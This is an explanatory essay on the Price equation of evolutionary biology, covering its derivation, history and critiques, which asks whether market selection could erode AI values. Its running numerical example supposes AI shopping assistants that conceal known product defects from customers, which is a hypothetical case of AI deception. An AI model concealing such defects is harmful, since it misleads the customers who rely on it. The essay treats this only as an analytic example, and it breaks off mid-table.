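# Does the Price equation predict anything, and what follows for arguments that markets will erode AI values?

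## What does the Price equation say?

The Price equation is a formula for the change in the average of some characteristic between two populations. It comes from evolutionary biology, where the two populations are usually a generation of parents and the generation of their offspring, and the characteristic might be the size of a deer's antlers or an animal's readiness to share food. The average can move because some members of the first population leave more successors than others, and it can also move because successors differ from the members they came from. The equation puts a number on each part. With w for the number of successors and z for the characteristic, it is

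w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The first term on the right is the selection term and the second is the transmission term.

Nothing in the formula refers to genes, and Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, lists applications from epidemiology to cosmology. AI is a recent application. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the equation while developing a model of AI systems that design their own successors, and cites a worry that selection among such systems could favour traits harmful to humans. One version of that worry is that if market competition rewards systems that behave badly, the systems in use will come to have worse values. How much the equation supports this argument depends on what kind of statement the equation is, and some critics call it a tautology.

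### George Price and his papers

George Price (1922–1975) was an American chemist who took up evolutionary theory in his forties with no professional experience in it. He had worked on the Manhattan Project, written popular science, and spent five years at IBM, where he last worked on mathematical optimisation by simulating private-enterprise markets. In 1967 he moved to London to study evolutionary biology, living on his savings, and the next year he joined the genetics department of University College London. *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* (Frank, 1995) reproduces parts of a grant proposal that Price wrote in 1969. Price wanted simple, transparent models that would yield rules of thumb, so that he could infer more about human evolution than fossils show.

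Price introduced the equation in *Selection and Covariance* (*Nature*, August 1970), a preliminary report on a new mathematical treatment of selection in general, applied for the moment to genes. He followed the frequency of a gene from parents to offspring. (His z is the number of offspring, which later authors write as w.) He also gave an example without genes. Suppose that students' chances of passing a course vary with their IQ, and that the course does not change their IQs. Then the covariance term alone gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enter and the students who finish. If the course does change IQs, the second term is needed too. Price wrote that recognising the covariance was "of no advantage for numerical calculation", but that it was useful for reasoning about evolution and building models.

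The geneticists Alan Robertson, in 1966, and C. C. Li, in 1967, derived the covariance part of the equation before Price did. Price added the second term, which makes the equation exact rather than approximate. His 1972 paper, *Extension of Covariance Selection Mathematics*, extended the full equation to selection that acts within and between groups at the same time, and to change of any kind, biological or not. He hoped for a general theory of selection modeled on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. In an essay published in 1995, twenty years after his death, he counted trial-and-error learning, the growth of crystals, and the rise and fall of firms and products as cases of selection.

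Few people noticed the equation at first. Grodwohl and Parker (2023), in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, recount from letters and archives that the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who had helped get the note into *Nature*, taught the method to students who mostly did not see the point. Hamilton came to wonder whether its appeal reflected some mental twist that only he and Price shared. The method came into use as a modelling tool in the early 1980s, when Jon Seger, a doctoral student at Harvard, applied it to the evolution of behaviour among relatives.

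### The quantities, with an example

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 AI shopping assistants are advising customers on what to buy at the start of a quarter. Fifty disclose the product defects they know of, and fifty conceal them. At the end of the quarter there are again 100 assistants. Forty are successors (copies or updated versions) of the disclosing assistants, and sixty are successors of the concealing ones. The companies have also retrained the assistants during the quarter. Of the disclosing assistants' successors, 95% still disclose defects, and of the concealing assistants' successors, 10% now do.

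The *trait value*, z, is the number that measures the characteristic of interest. Here it is 1 for an assistant that discloses and 0 for one that conceals, but it could also be a fraction, such as the proportion of cases in which an assistant discloses. The *mean*, z̄, is the average of z over the population, which starts at 0.50. A bar over any letter denotes a mean, as does E( ), and Δ denotes a change.

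*Fitness*, w, is the number of successors that a member of the first population has in the second. The fifty disclosing assistants left forty successors, so w for that group is 40/50, or 0.8. For the concealing group it is 60/50, or 1.2. These are group averages, but because everyone in a group has the same z, using them gives the same result as calculating with each assistant separately. Mean fitness, w̄, is 1.0 because the total number of assistants did not change.

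*Covariance* measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. Cov(w, z) is the average, over all members, of fitness minus mean fitness multiplied by trait value minus mean trait value. A disclosing assistant has fitness 0.2 below the mean and a trait value 0.5 above it, so its product is −0.10. A concealing assistant has fitness 0.2 above the mean and a trait value 0.5 below it, so its product is also −0.10. The covariance is therefore −0.10, which is negative because disclosure went along with fewer successors. An equivalent formula that is easier to use is Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − w̄z̄.

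The *variance*, Var(z), is the covariance of z with itself, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Here it is 0.25. The *regression slope* of fitness on the trait, β, is the slope of the least-squares line through a plot of w against z. It equals Cov(w, z)/Var(z), which is −0.4 here. With only two trait values, the line joins two points, and fitness falls by 0.4 of a successor from z = 0 to z = 1.

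### The derivation

Number the members of the first population i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let qᵢ be the share of the population that member i makes up. (The members can be groups, so the two lineages will do, with a share of one half each.) The derivation in Frank begins with the change in the mean, which is the new mean minus the old one:

Δz̄ = Σ q′ᵢz′ᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

The primed letters are defined in an unusual way. The term q′ᵢ is the share of the second population that comes *from* i, whether or not those successors resemble i, and z′ᵢ is their average trait value. The first sum still covers the whole second population, grouped by origin.

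A member's share of the second population is its old share scaled by its relative success, so q′ᵢ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄. Write Δzᵢ for the difference between a member and its successors, so that z′ᵢ = zᵢ + Δzᵢ. Putting both into the first line gives

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ(wᵢ/w̄)(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Now multiply through by w̄ and collect the pieces that contain Δzᵢ:

w̄Δz̄ = (Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − w̄z̄) + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

The bracket is E(wz) − w̄z̄, which is the covariance. The last sum is the mean of w times Δz. That is the Price equation:

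w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

A member without successors has no z′ᵢ, but its fitness is zero, so it adds nothing to the last sum whatever value we give z′ᵢ. Price set the difference between z′ᵢ and zᵢ to zero in this case. Some authors, including Gardner, measure fitness relative to the average, which makes mean fitness 1 and removes the w̄ on the left.

Since the covariance equals the slope times the variance, the equation also has a *regression form*:

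w̄Δz̄ = β Var(z) + E(wΔz)

β Var(z) equals the covariance by definition, however badly the line fits the individual points, so writing the covariance this way does not assume a linear relationship between fitness and the trait. What the slope means when the fit is bad is a separate question.

The regression form separates the slope of fitness on the trait from the trait's variance, which the covariance combines. In August 1973 Price told Hamilton that the equation had turned out less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish the pressure of selection from the properties of the population, as Grodwohl and Parker report. A small selection term can mean that the trait hardly matters to success, or only that nearly everyone is alike. Suppose that only ten of the hundred assistants had disclosed defects at the start, with the same fitnesses of 0.8 for those that disclosed and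 1.2 for the rest. The slope would still be −0.4, but the variance would be 0.09 instead of 0.25, so the selection term would shrink from −0.10 to −0.036.

### The first quarter, term by term

| | Disclosing lineage | Concealing lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants at the start | 50 | 50 |
| Trait value, z | 1 | 0 |
| Successors | 40 | 60 |
| Fitness, w | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Successors that disclose | 38 (95%) | 6 (10%) |
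| Change from predecessor to successors, Δz | −0.05 | +0.10 |

The selection term is the covariance, −0.10. For the transmission term, multiply each lineage's fitness by its Δz and average over the two:

E(wΔz) = ½ × 0.8 × (−0.05) + ½ × 1.2 × 0.10 = −0.02 + 0.06 = +0.04

The two terms add up to −0.06. Mean fitness is 1, so this is also the change in the mean, and the share of assistants that disclose falls from 0.50 to 0.44. A direct count gives the same result, with 38 disclosing assistants from one lineage and 6 from the other, or 44 in 100. If the companies had not retrained anything, the second term would have been zero and the share would have fallen to 0.40.

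Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, gets the same split more directly by applying the product rule of calculus to differences of finite size. A mean is a sum of shares times values. Changing the shares while holding the values fixed moves the assistants' mean by −0.10. Then changing the values, at the new shares, moves it by +0.04. Demographers use the same arithmetic to divide the gap between two countries' death rates into a part due to differences in the ages of their people and a part due to differences in mortality at each age.

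The size of each term also depends on the order in which the changes are counted. By convention, Price's equation counts the change in shares first and the change in values second. In the reverse order, retraining would contribute +0.025 and the shift between lineages −0.085, with the same total of −0.06.

The second term is loosely called "transmission", but it covers everything that makes successors differ from their predecessors, which can include more selection. If the companies had trained several candidate versions of each assistant and kept the ones that sold the most, one could apply the equation again inside the transmission term, as Frank does for groups of organisms. This would split the term into a covariance among the candidates and a smaller transmission term. So what counts as selection depends on the level at which one applies the equation.

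### A predecessor for every successor

The derivation requires only two separate sets, a number z for each element of both, and a relation that ties every element of the second set to exactly one element of the first (Borgstede 2025, *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*). *When science mirrors life* (2020), a study of how Price came to the equation, emphasizes that the relation need not be biological descent. In his example of the course, each student who finishes is tied to the same student at enrolment.

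The third requirement can fail outside biology. An assistant that a new company builds from scratch has no predecessor among the hundred, and one made by merging two older systems has two. Sexual reproduction raises the same problem, and Price dealt with it by counting successful gametes, the sperm and eggs that form offspring, because each gamete comes from a single parent. Borgstede deals with it more generally by letting a successor belong to several predecessors in different degrees. He adds that in cultural transmission, where two people can learn from each other, it may be hard to say who the parents are.

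Even where a map exists, it may not be the only one, and the two terms depend on which one the analyst picks. For the same hundred assistants at the end of the quarter, 44 of which disclose, an analyst could ignore where their code came from and trace each one to a predecessor that behaved as it does, on the ground that it fills the same place in the market. The disclosing group then has 44 successors and a fitness of 0.88, the concealing group has 56 and a fitness of 1.12, and no successor differs from its predecessor. The selection term becomes −0.06 and the transmission term becomes zero. The populations and the total change are the same as before, but the retraining no longer appears in either term. The equation holds under either map, so choosing between them requires a view of what counts as a successor, which will often be less obvious for AI than for deer.

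None of these calculations used information about why the numbers took the values they did. Nor does the general derivation. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) states, "We have not assumed anything about the nature of the values". The concealing assistants may have gained ground because customers bought more from them, or because a large retailer that happened to use them had a good quarter. The selection term also includes luck if it is calculated from realised counts of successors, though one can replace the counts with expected values, as Gardner describes. The retraining may have been a response to a new law or a side effect of an unrelated update. The terms are −0.10 and +0.04 in all these cases, and they don't show whether the fitnesses will still be 0.8 and 1.2 in the second quarter.

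## Is it only an accounting identity, and does that make it empty?

The Price equation is an *identity*, meaning that it holds whatever the data are. Both sides are calculated from the same list of how many successors each assistant left and what those successors were like, so they are equal for any such list. The equation would still have held if the disclosing assistants had gained ground in the first quarter instead of losing it, or if the companies had retrained every assistant to conceal defects.

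Critics and defenders agree that the Price equation is an identity. Matthijs van Veelen, an economist at the University of Amsterdam and the equation's most persistent critic, writes in *The Generalized Price Equation* (2024) that it holds whatever the parent and offspring populations are. Gardner, who defends it, writes that it comes from rearranging notation and not from physical laws, and is therefore "not a prediction". Frank, another defender, believes he was the first to call it a "mathematical tautology". In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), he recalls asking in his 1995 history of Price's work which problems the equation could solve that other methods could not, and answering that there were none. He complains that critics later presented the same point as their own discovery.

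The disagreement is about whether an identity can be worth having.

### Three complaints under one name

People tend to use the word "tautology" for three separate complaints about the Price equation. The first is that it has no empirical content, so no observation could count against it. The second is that nobody can apply it repeatedly to predict later steps, because the result for one step lacks information needed for the next (it has no *dynamic sufficiency*). The third is that its terms have no fixed meaning outside simple linear models, which *The problem with the price equation* (2020) presents as the drawback of its generality.

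The example of the hundred shopping assistants shows that these complaints are independent. An analyst who assumes that the fitnesses of 0.8 and 1.2 and the effects of retraining stay fixed can calculate forward any number of quarters. And because disclosure takes only the values 0 and 1, a straight line always fits the average fitnesses, which removes the usual worry about what the slope means. The equation still has no empirical content, because the forecast for the second quarter comes from the assumption of fixed fitnesses. If the forecast fails, the assumption was wrong and the equation still holds.

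### The footballer's advice

In 2005, van Veelen raised the charge that the Price equation is empty. Baravalle and Luque, in *Towards a Pricean foundation for cultural evolutionary theory* (2022), summarise it as the concern that a mere identity is of doubtful practical use. Van Veelen and three colleagues pressed the charge further in *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent* (2012), comparing the equation to the Dutch footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that a team must always make sure to score one goal more than its opponent, which is always correct but doesn't help any team win.

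Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield quoted this critique with approval in their book *SuperCooperators* (2011). In the passage that Frank reproduces, they also warn that the equation can mislead biologists into thinking they have built a model of the system they are studying, and that answers seem to pop out of it "like rabbits from a magician's hat". This accusation is more serious than the football joke, because people who mistake a truism for a model can come to believe things they have no evidence for.

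In 1992 the biologist David Queller used the Price equation to derive a result that others cite to support the claim that any model of selection between groups can be recast in terms of *inclusive fitness*, which counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as on its own. In their 2012 paper, Van Veelen and his colleagues tested this claim on a simple model and found that it did not hold. An identity alone cannot produce a false conclusion, so the argument must have relied on a further, unstated assumption. They similarly write that one can typically repair such results by adding assumptions or stating the implicit ones.

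Frank replies that such criticism concerns applications, which always add assumptions to the equation or drop part of it. That seems right, but it defends only the equation, not how people use it, and a method that makes assumptions easy to forget has a real drawback. The case is also still in dispute. Gardner counts the equivalence of the two approaches among the equation's main achievements. One approach uses regression to split the covariance between trait and fitness into the effects of an individual's own trait and those of its partners' traits. The other splits it into a part between groups and a part within them, and the total is the same either way. The arithmetic is beyond doubt, but what the parts represent in a particular model is a separate question, which belongs with the complaint about meaning.

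Van Veelen (2024) points out that even when the algebra is correct, it is easy to mistake one side of an identity for an explanation of the other, because the two sides always match. Suppose someone asks why fewer assistants disclose defects than before, and is told that selection was acting against disclosure. If the only evidence is the selection term of −0.10, this answer merely repeats that the disclosing lineage shrank relative to the other. Explaining the shrinkage would require a fact from outside the equation, for instance that customers abandon a purchase when an assistant mentions a defect.

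### A definition of selection

Gardner replies that the value of Cruyff's advice depends on who is asking. A child learning the game may well need to hear that a team wins "by scoring more goals than the other team". On Gardner's view, the Price equation similarly explains what selection is, by defining it as the covariance between fitness and a trait. A model of a particular population could not provide this definition, because its assumptions are narrower than the concept.

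A definition can be better or worse, even though it isn't true or false. It might exclude cases that plainly belong, include cases that don't, or give results that depend on an arbitrary choice. So we can assess Gardner's defence by comparing his definition with others.

Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, describes a child who takes all the red balls from a bin of red, green and blue ones. The child has clearly selected by colour, but the selection term requires a number for each ball, and colours have no inherent numerical values. If the bin starts with equal numbers of each colour, the mean value of the balls taken is lower than the bin's original mean when red is 0, green 1 and blue 2, higher when red is 2, green 1 and blue 0, and the same when red is 1, green 0 and blue 2. The usual remedy is to treat redness, greenness and blueness as three separate traits, each with the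 value 0 or 1, and to write an equation for each. Mann prefers to define selection by the change it makes in the whole distribution of types.

Similarly, the equation can fail to detect selection on ordinary numerical traits. If the largest and smallest animals in a population die and the medium-sized ones survive, the mean size may not change, and the selection term for size is then zero. To detect this kind of selection, an analyst has to apply the equation to a different trait, the squared distance from the mean.

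Price's definition can also count luck as selection. *The mirror of physics* (Luque and Baravalle, 2021) gives the same formula for selection and *drift*, the effect of chance on who reproduces, but counts a change as selection only if the trait causes differences in fitness. Applying this stricter definition takes information that a list of parents and offspring does not contain.

The philosopher Samir Okasha favours yet another version, which reverses the order by counting the change in values first. Its advantage is that fitness appears in only one of the two terms. Frank offers a counterexample in which most animals have offspring just like themselves, while a few very sick ones leave no offspring but would have passed on a distorted trait if they had reproduced. Okasha's version includes a transmission bias that never took place, while Price's does not. Frank would keep both versions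 and use whichever suits the problem.

Gardner's defence therefore partly succeeds. The equation defines selection precisely, and the definition is not empty, because biologists can give reasons for and against it. But it is one of several definitions, and it is always relative to a trait that someone has chosen and quantified.

### What stays the same

Frank argues that much of mathematics consists of showing that one object has several forms. He quotes the mathematician Barry Mazur, who gives the example of 1729, which is also 1 + 12³. Both expressions name the same number, but each draws attention to something different about it. Frank thinks that writing selection as a covariance similarly brings out what is *invariant*, or stays the same while the details vary. If two sets of fitnesses and trait values have the same covariance and the same mean fitness, they give the same change by selection,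 so an analyst can ignore their other differences when calculating that change.

The selection term can be the same for populations that end up very different, so its usefulness depends on whether one wants to ignore those differences. In the first quarter the disclosing lineage shrank by a fifth, for a selection term of −0.10. Now suppose that only ten assistants disclosed at the start and left no successors, while the other ninety grew to a hundred. The selection term is again −0.10. Selection lowers the mean equally in both cases, but in the second no disclosing assistants are left. Price complained to Hamilton about this same feature in 1973.

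Frank's more ambitious example comes from statistics. The variance of relative fitness equals the sum, over lineages, of the squared change in share divided by the original share. For the assistants, this is 0.1²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5, or 0.04. The sum is a form of *Fisher information*, which measures how much data reveal about an unknown quantity, and Frank takes the match to mean that a population under selection accumulates information about its environment. In a note added after publication, he says he oversimplified, because the exact expression needs another scaling factor. He later extended the argument to thermodynamics and probability in *The Price Equation Program*, which describes it as "a broad framing of conjectures".

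The historical evidence is stronger. Group selection was a confused subject in the 1970s, and Frank credits Price with clarifying the levels of selection by applying the equation again within its own second term. He grants that other methods could reach the same results and that the equation is the wrong tool for many problems. His remaining claim, that the notation has helped scientists think, is plausible, but it could be true even of an equation with no empirical content.

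### The comparison with Newton

*Foundations of ecological and evolutionary change* (2024) reports that evolutionary biologists almost universally regard the Price equation as fundamental. Luque and Baravalle try to explain how it can be both fundamental and nearly empty. They picture a mature theory as an upside-down tree, with a very general principle at the top and more specific laws branching off below it. Their example is Newton's second law, which equates force with mass times acceleration. Alone, it does little more than define force. It begins to describe the world when a physicist adds a law for a particular force, such as gravity or the pull of a spring. They argue that the Price equation has the same position in evolutionary theory, and that biologists obtain specific models by adding assumptions to it.

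The *breeder's equation*, which animal breeders use to forecast the result of choosing which animals to mate, is a good example. Following Frank's derivation, let mean fitness be 1, and split each parent's trait into a part g that it passes on and a remainder ε that it does not, so that z = g + ε and ε averages zero. The offspring of each parent then have the value g, which means that Δz = −ε, and the transmission term becomes −Cov(w, ε). The selection term is Cov(w, g) + Cov(w, ε). When we add the two, the parts with ε cancel:

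Δz̄ = Cov(w, g)

Now suppose also that Cov(w, g)/Cov(w, z) equals Var(g)/Var(z), which is the trait's heritability. Then the change in the mean equals the selection term multiplied by the heritability. This result can be wrong. For example, if offspring resemble their parents partly because they grew up in the same field, the split into g and ε fails, and the forecast may fail too.

Luque and Baravalle also describe a case with real animals. In 2008 the ecologists Coulson and Tuljapurkar derived a version of the equation for populations in which parents and offspring are alive at the same time, and applied it to red deer. Survival selected strongly on the trait as the deer aged, but the mean did not change because offspring differed from their parents by enough to cancel the effect. This finding came from measurements of the deer. The equation showed that if selection was strong and the mean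 did not change, something in the other terms had to be offsetting the selection.

The comparison with Newton is weaker than it looks. A physicist can calculate the gravitational force on a satellite from its mass and its distance from the earth, without first watching it accelerate. Biologists have no such general formula for fitness and must work out what affects it in each species and setting. Luque and Baravalle acknowledge the difference but don't think it is fundamental, because friction and the pull of a spring also depend on context. They concede more in a conference talk, *Kinematic and Dynamical Aspects of the Price Equation*, where they class the equation as kinematics, the description of motion without its causes, and say that evolutionary biology has a "constellation of laws", whereas mechanics has a single law of motion.

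The Price equation also unifies models easily because it is an identity. Two models that contradict each other can both start from it, since each adds its own assumptions. Deriving a model from the equation therefore doesn't support the model, but it does help in comparing models, because it shows which assumptions each one needs.

### Three ways for songs to get simpler

The most concrete defence is Nettle (2020), *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, which accepts that the equation is a tautology and predicts nothing, then shows how to use it. Nettle's example is a population whose songs become more predictable over time, with fewer kinds of step between notes and more repetition. He measures this by the songs' *entropy*, which is low when a listener can easily guess the next note. Selection is one possible explanation, because simple songs are easier to sing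 and remember and so may have outcompeted the others.

Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over twenty generations, with each new singer learning from five in the generation before, under three sets of rules.

| What the singers do | Selection term | Transmission term | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners prefer teachers with simple songs and copy them without bias | Negative | About zero | Falls |
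| Learners choose teachers at random but simplify what they hear | About zero | Negative | Falls |
| Learners prefer teachers with elaborate songs but simplify them a good deal | Positive | Negative, and larger | Falls |

The three curves of falling entropy look almost identical, but selection produced only the first. It had no part in the second and worked against the third. A steady change in one direction is better evidence of selection in genetics, because organisms copy DNA faithfully and the transmission term is usually close to zero. Songs are copied less faithfully, since people who learn them forget parts, tidy them up or change them on purpose.

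The identity is useful here because it exposes an inference that many people would make without noticing. But it doesn't show which of the three histories took place. To find out, a researcher needs a record of who learned from whom and what each of them sang. Nettle had one because he wrote the simulation, but researchers studying real songs would rarely have it.

Baravalle and Luque defend the equation but raise a further objection. They consider it "largely conventional" whether people's learning preferences count as selection or as a bias in transmission. They propose counting anything that changes the content of a song or belief as transmission, and anything that changes only how common it is as selection. Nettle's cases fit this rule because choosing a teacher and misremembering a tune are separate events. A singer who half-learns several songs and keeps performing the catchiest parts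 of each would be harder to classify.

### The equation of exchange

Economists have long used identities such as the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which splits the wage gap between two groups of workers into a part due to differences in characteristics such as schooling and a part due to differences in pay for the same characteristics. Frank showed in 2026 that this decomposition uses the same algebra as the Price equation, and that both only describe a difference until someone adds assumptions about causes.

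A more familiar accounting identity is the equation of exchange, MV = PY. M is the amount of money in an economy, P is the price level, and Y is the quantity of goods and services the economy produces in a year. V is the *velocity* of money, or how many times a year the average dollar pays for that output. Economists don't observe velocity directly but calculate it by dividing PY by M, so the equation always holds.

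If the amount of money grows by 10% and output by 2%, the equation of exchange alone doesn't determine what happens to prices. They must rise by about 8% if velocity stays constant, but they fall by about 3% if velocity falls by 10%. Monetarists such as Milton Friedman held that velocity was predictable enough to make money growth a useful guide to inflation. That is a claim about how people and banks behave, and it can turn out to be false. Between 2008 and 2014, the US Federal Reserve more than quadrupled the monetary base (currency plus bank reserves), yet consumer prices rose by less than 2% a year. Banks held most of the new money as reserves, so the velocity of the base fell sharply. Anyone who forecast high inflation by assuming that this velocity would stay constant was wrong, even though the equation of exchange still held.

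In the Price equation, w and Δz play the same role as velocity. An analyst calculates them from the same records that give the change in the mean, and can forecast that change only by assuming how they will behave. This is harder than for velocity, which is a single number, because every lineage has its own w and Δz.

The equation of exchange is still useful. An economist who expects the money supply to double without affecting prices has to say whether output will rise or velocity will fall. The Price equation constrains arguments in a similar way. Someone who believes that customers are steadily moving to assistants that conceal defects, but that the share of assistants disclosing them will hold steady, has to explain what will make some assistants start disclosing them.

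### What a speaker has to specify

The equation rules out inconsistent accounts of this kind, but not any course of events. Even a population that doesn't meet its requirements doesn't refute it. In 2009, Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith added a term for successors without predecessors, such as assistants from a new company, and the extended equation is also an identity. Frank gives a simplified version. If newcomers make up a tenth of the final population and all of them conceal defects, the change in the mean is 0.9 × (−0.06) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.50), or −0.104.

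The Price equation does require claims about selection to be specific. Gardner lists four things that anyone making such a claim must identify: the units that succeed or fail, the population in which they compete, the trait, and the measure of success. He adds that a covariance between the trait and the measure of success counts only if the measure is a growth factor, meaning the number by which a unit's old share is multiplied to get its new one. The claim must also specify which successors belong to which predecessors, and over what period.

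These choices can reverse the conclusion. The first quarter's negative selection term came from counting each assistant's successors. Suppose we instead weight assistants by the customers they serve. At the start, the disclosing assistants serve half of all customers. By the end, their forty successors serve 60%, spread evenly among them, and the concealing assistants' sixty successors share the other 40% evenly. Fitness is now 1.2 for the disclosing lineage and 0.8 for the concealing one, so the selection term is +0.10. With retraining included, the proportion of customers whose assistant discloses defects rises from 0.50 to 0.61. Both calculations describe the same assistants in the same quarter, so anyone who says that the market is selecting against disclosure has to specify whether they are counting successors or customers.

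## Can it say what happens next?

Suppose an analyst has settled these questions and is counting successors. The first quarter's covariance term is then −0.10 and its transmission term is +0.04, so the share of assistants that disclose defects has fallen from 0.50 to 0.44. To calculate the share at the end of the second quarter, the analyst needs a new covariance and a new transmission term, but the first quarter's result contains only the new share.

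A model has *dynamic sufficiency* if its outputs at one step supply everything needed to compute the next. A compound-interest formula has it because, at a fixed interest rate, each year's balance is enough to calculate the following year's. The term goes back to the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who asked in *The Genetic Basis of Evolutionary Change* (1974) what one must measure in a population to predict its future. Karev, in *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection*, credits Lewontin with first noticing that the Price equation lacks this property.

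Whether a measurement is sufficient depends on the process that changes the population. *The Generational Cycle of State Spaces and Adequate Genetical Representation* (Lloyd, Lewontin and Feldman, 2008) illustrates this with a plant that has two variants of a gene, A and a, in equal numbers and with no selection. If the plants mate at random, a quarter of the offspring are AA, half are Aa and a quarter are aa, so the frequency of A gives the whole make-up of the population. If each plant fertilises itself instead, AA and aa plants breed true but Aa plants have offspring of all three kinds, so the proportion of Aa plants halves every generation. The frequency of A stays at one half throughout, so a botanist who recorded only that frequency would not see that the Aa plants were dying out.

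### Two second quarters

The simplest forecast for the assistants assumes that nothing about the process changes. The disclosing assistants still leave 0.8 successors each and the concealing ones 1.2, and after retraining 95% and 10% of those successors disclose defects. If p is the share that disclose at the start of a quarter, the share at the end is

p′ = [0.95 × 0.8p + 0.10 × 1.2(1 − p)] / [0.8p + 1.2(1 − p)]

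With p = 0.44, the numerator is 0.3344 + 0.0672 = 0.4016 and the denominator is 1.024, so the share falls to 0.392. It then falls to 0.356, then to 0.329, and is 0.28 after two years.

The share levels off at about 0.264 and never reaches zero. Setting p′ equal to p gives p² − 1.4p + 0.3 = 0, and 0.264 is the only solution between 0 and 1. At that point the selection term is −0.078 and the transmission term is +0.078. Selection against disclosure is still nearly as strong as in the first quarter, but retraining replaces the disclosing assistants as fast as selection removes them.

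Suppose instead that some customers want an assistant that will warn them about defects. When fewer assistants do this, each one that does gets more of these customers' business. This is *frequency dependence*, in which a type's fitness changes with how common it is. Let the fitness of the disclosing assistants be 0.8 + 10(0.5 − p), and keep everything else the same. At p = 0.50 the added term is zero, so the first quarter is exactly as before. At p = 0.44 the fitness of the disclosing assistants is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and they now do better than the concealing ones.

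| Second quarter, starting from 0.44 | Fixed fitnesses | Frequency dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness of disclosing assistants | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Fitness of concealing assistants | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Mean fitness, w̄ | 1.024 | 1.288 |
| Selection term | −0.099 | +0.049 |
| Transmission term | +0.050 | +0.036 |
| Change in the share (sum of the terms, divided by w̄) | −0.048 | +0.067 |
| Share that disclose at the end | 0.392 | 0.507 |

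Under frequency dependence, the share rises to 0.507, then drops to 0.428 in the third quarter because disclosing assistants have become common again. The swings grow for a while, and the share ends up alternating between about 0.37 and 0.53. The multiplier of 10 is deliberately steep, but with a multiplier of 1 the share would still fall in the second quarter, to 0.41.

The Price equation holds exactly in both columns. Because the two processes produce the same first quarter, no analyst could tell from that quarter's successors which column to expect. Nettle makes the same point about songs, where the covariances may differ in the next generation of singers.

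### Why the mean is not enough

This example has only two types of assistant, so the only difficulty is knowing their fitnesses. With more types, forecasting from the mean fails even if every type's fitness is known and never changes.

Suppose that an assistant can disclose any fraction z of the defects it knows of, that its fitness is 1.2 − 0.4z, and that there is no retraining. The slope of fitness on the trait is −0.4, so the regression form gives

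w̄Δz̄ = −0.4 Var(z)

To use this again in the second quarter, one needs the new variance. The variance is itself a mean, the average squared distance from z̄, so one can apply the Price equation to it. The result is

Var′(z) = Var(z) − 0.4 E[(z − z̄)³]/w̄ − (Δz̄)²

where the last part corrects for the movement of the mean. The new quantity, E[(z − z̄)³], is the third *moment* of the distribution, which measures how lopsided it is. (The variance is the second moment, and higher moments are averages of higher powers.) The variance after next therefore depends on the new third moment, which depends on the fourth, and so on without end.

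Two invented populations show the effect. In one, half the assistants disclose 30% of defects and half disclose 70%. In the other, 80% disclose 40% of defects and 20% disclose 90%. Both populations have a mean of 0.50 and a variance of 0.04, so in the first quarter both means fall by 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016, to 0.484. But the third moment is zero in the first population and 0.012 in the second, so after one quarter their variances are 0.0397 and 0.0349. In the second quarter, the means fall by 0.0158 and 0.0139.

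This small difference grows. Without new types, selection eventually leaves only the type with the highest fitness, so the first population ends with a mean of 0.30 and the second with 0.40. Karev observes that established theory covers the start and end of such a process. The Price equation gives the first step, and under a principle named after the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, only the types with the highest average growth remain if the distribution settles down. Predicting anything in between requires more information about the starting population than its mean and variance.

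Physicists have the same problem with gases. The equations for a gas's density, flow, pressure and heat flux each contain a higher-order moment, as *Unit-Circle Moment Closure* (2026) describes. Physicists stop the regress with a rule, called a *moment closure*, that expresses the higher moments in terms of lower ones. The rule is an extra assumption, because distributions with the same low moments can have different tails or different numbers of peaks. *Moment Closure* (2015), a review of these methods, reports that there is no unified theory of how to choose a closure and that researchers mostly tune theirs to a particular application.

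### Assumptions that close the system

The easiest case is a population with only two types. If their trait values are 0 and 1, the mean is the share of the second type, and that share determines the variance and every other moment. Rice (2008), in *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, points out that one can then calculate forward indefinitely from the mean and the fitnesses. That is why both columns of the table could continue past the second quarter. With three or more types, one needs a further assumption, such as random mating in plants.

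Researchers usually assume that a continuously varying trait has a *normal distribution*, the symmetrical bell curve, which is fully determined by its mean and variance. Karev (2008), in *On mathematical theory of selection*, proves that if a type's growth rate rises or falls in a straight line with the trait, a normal trait remains normal and its variance does not change. The same strength of selection then moves the mean by the same amount in every period, so one can predict later changes in the mean by repeating the first step.

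The result also relies on the normal distribution having no upper or lower limit, so that selection never runs out of more extreme individuals to favour. But an assistant cannot disclose fewer than zero of the defects it knows of, and a hundred assistants contain no one-in-a-million type. The forecast would be roughly right for them at first, but would later depend on assistants that do not exist.

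Karev's more general solution does without the bell curve but requires the whole starting distribution. If a type has the fixed fitness w, then after t periods its numbers have multiplied by w a total of t times, or by wᵗ. The mean of any trait z that does not change in transmission is therefore

z̄ after t periods = E(zwᵗ)/E(wᵗ)

where both averages are over the *starting* population. The calculation needs no new covariance at each step. If the trait of interest is fitness itself, the mean after t periods is E(wᵗ⁺¹)/E(wᵗ).

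Karev works out several cases, and the results depend heavily on the shape of the starting distribution. The table applies Karev's formulas to three starting populations, each with a mean fitness of 1 and a variance of 0.25. One has a gamma distribution, with a tail of increasingly rare high values. Another has a log-normal distribution, with a heavier tail. The third has a beta distribution, with a maximum fitness of 2 in this example.

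| Periods elapsed | Mean fitness, gamma start | Mean fitness, log-normal start | Mean fitness, beta start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
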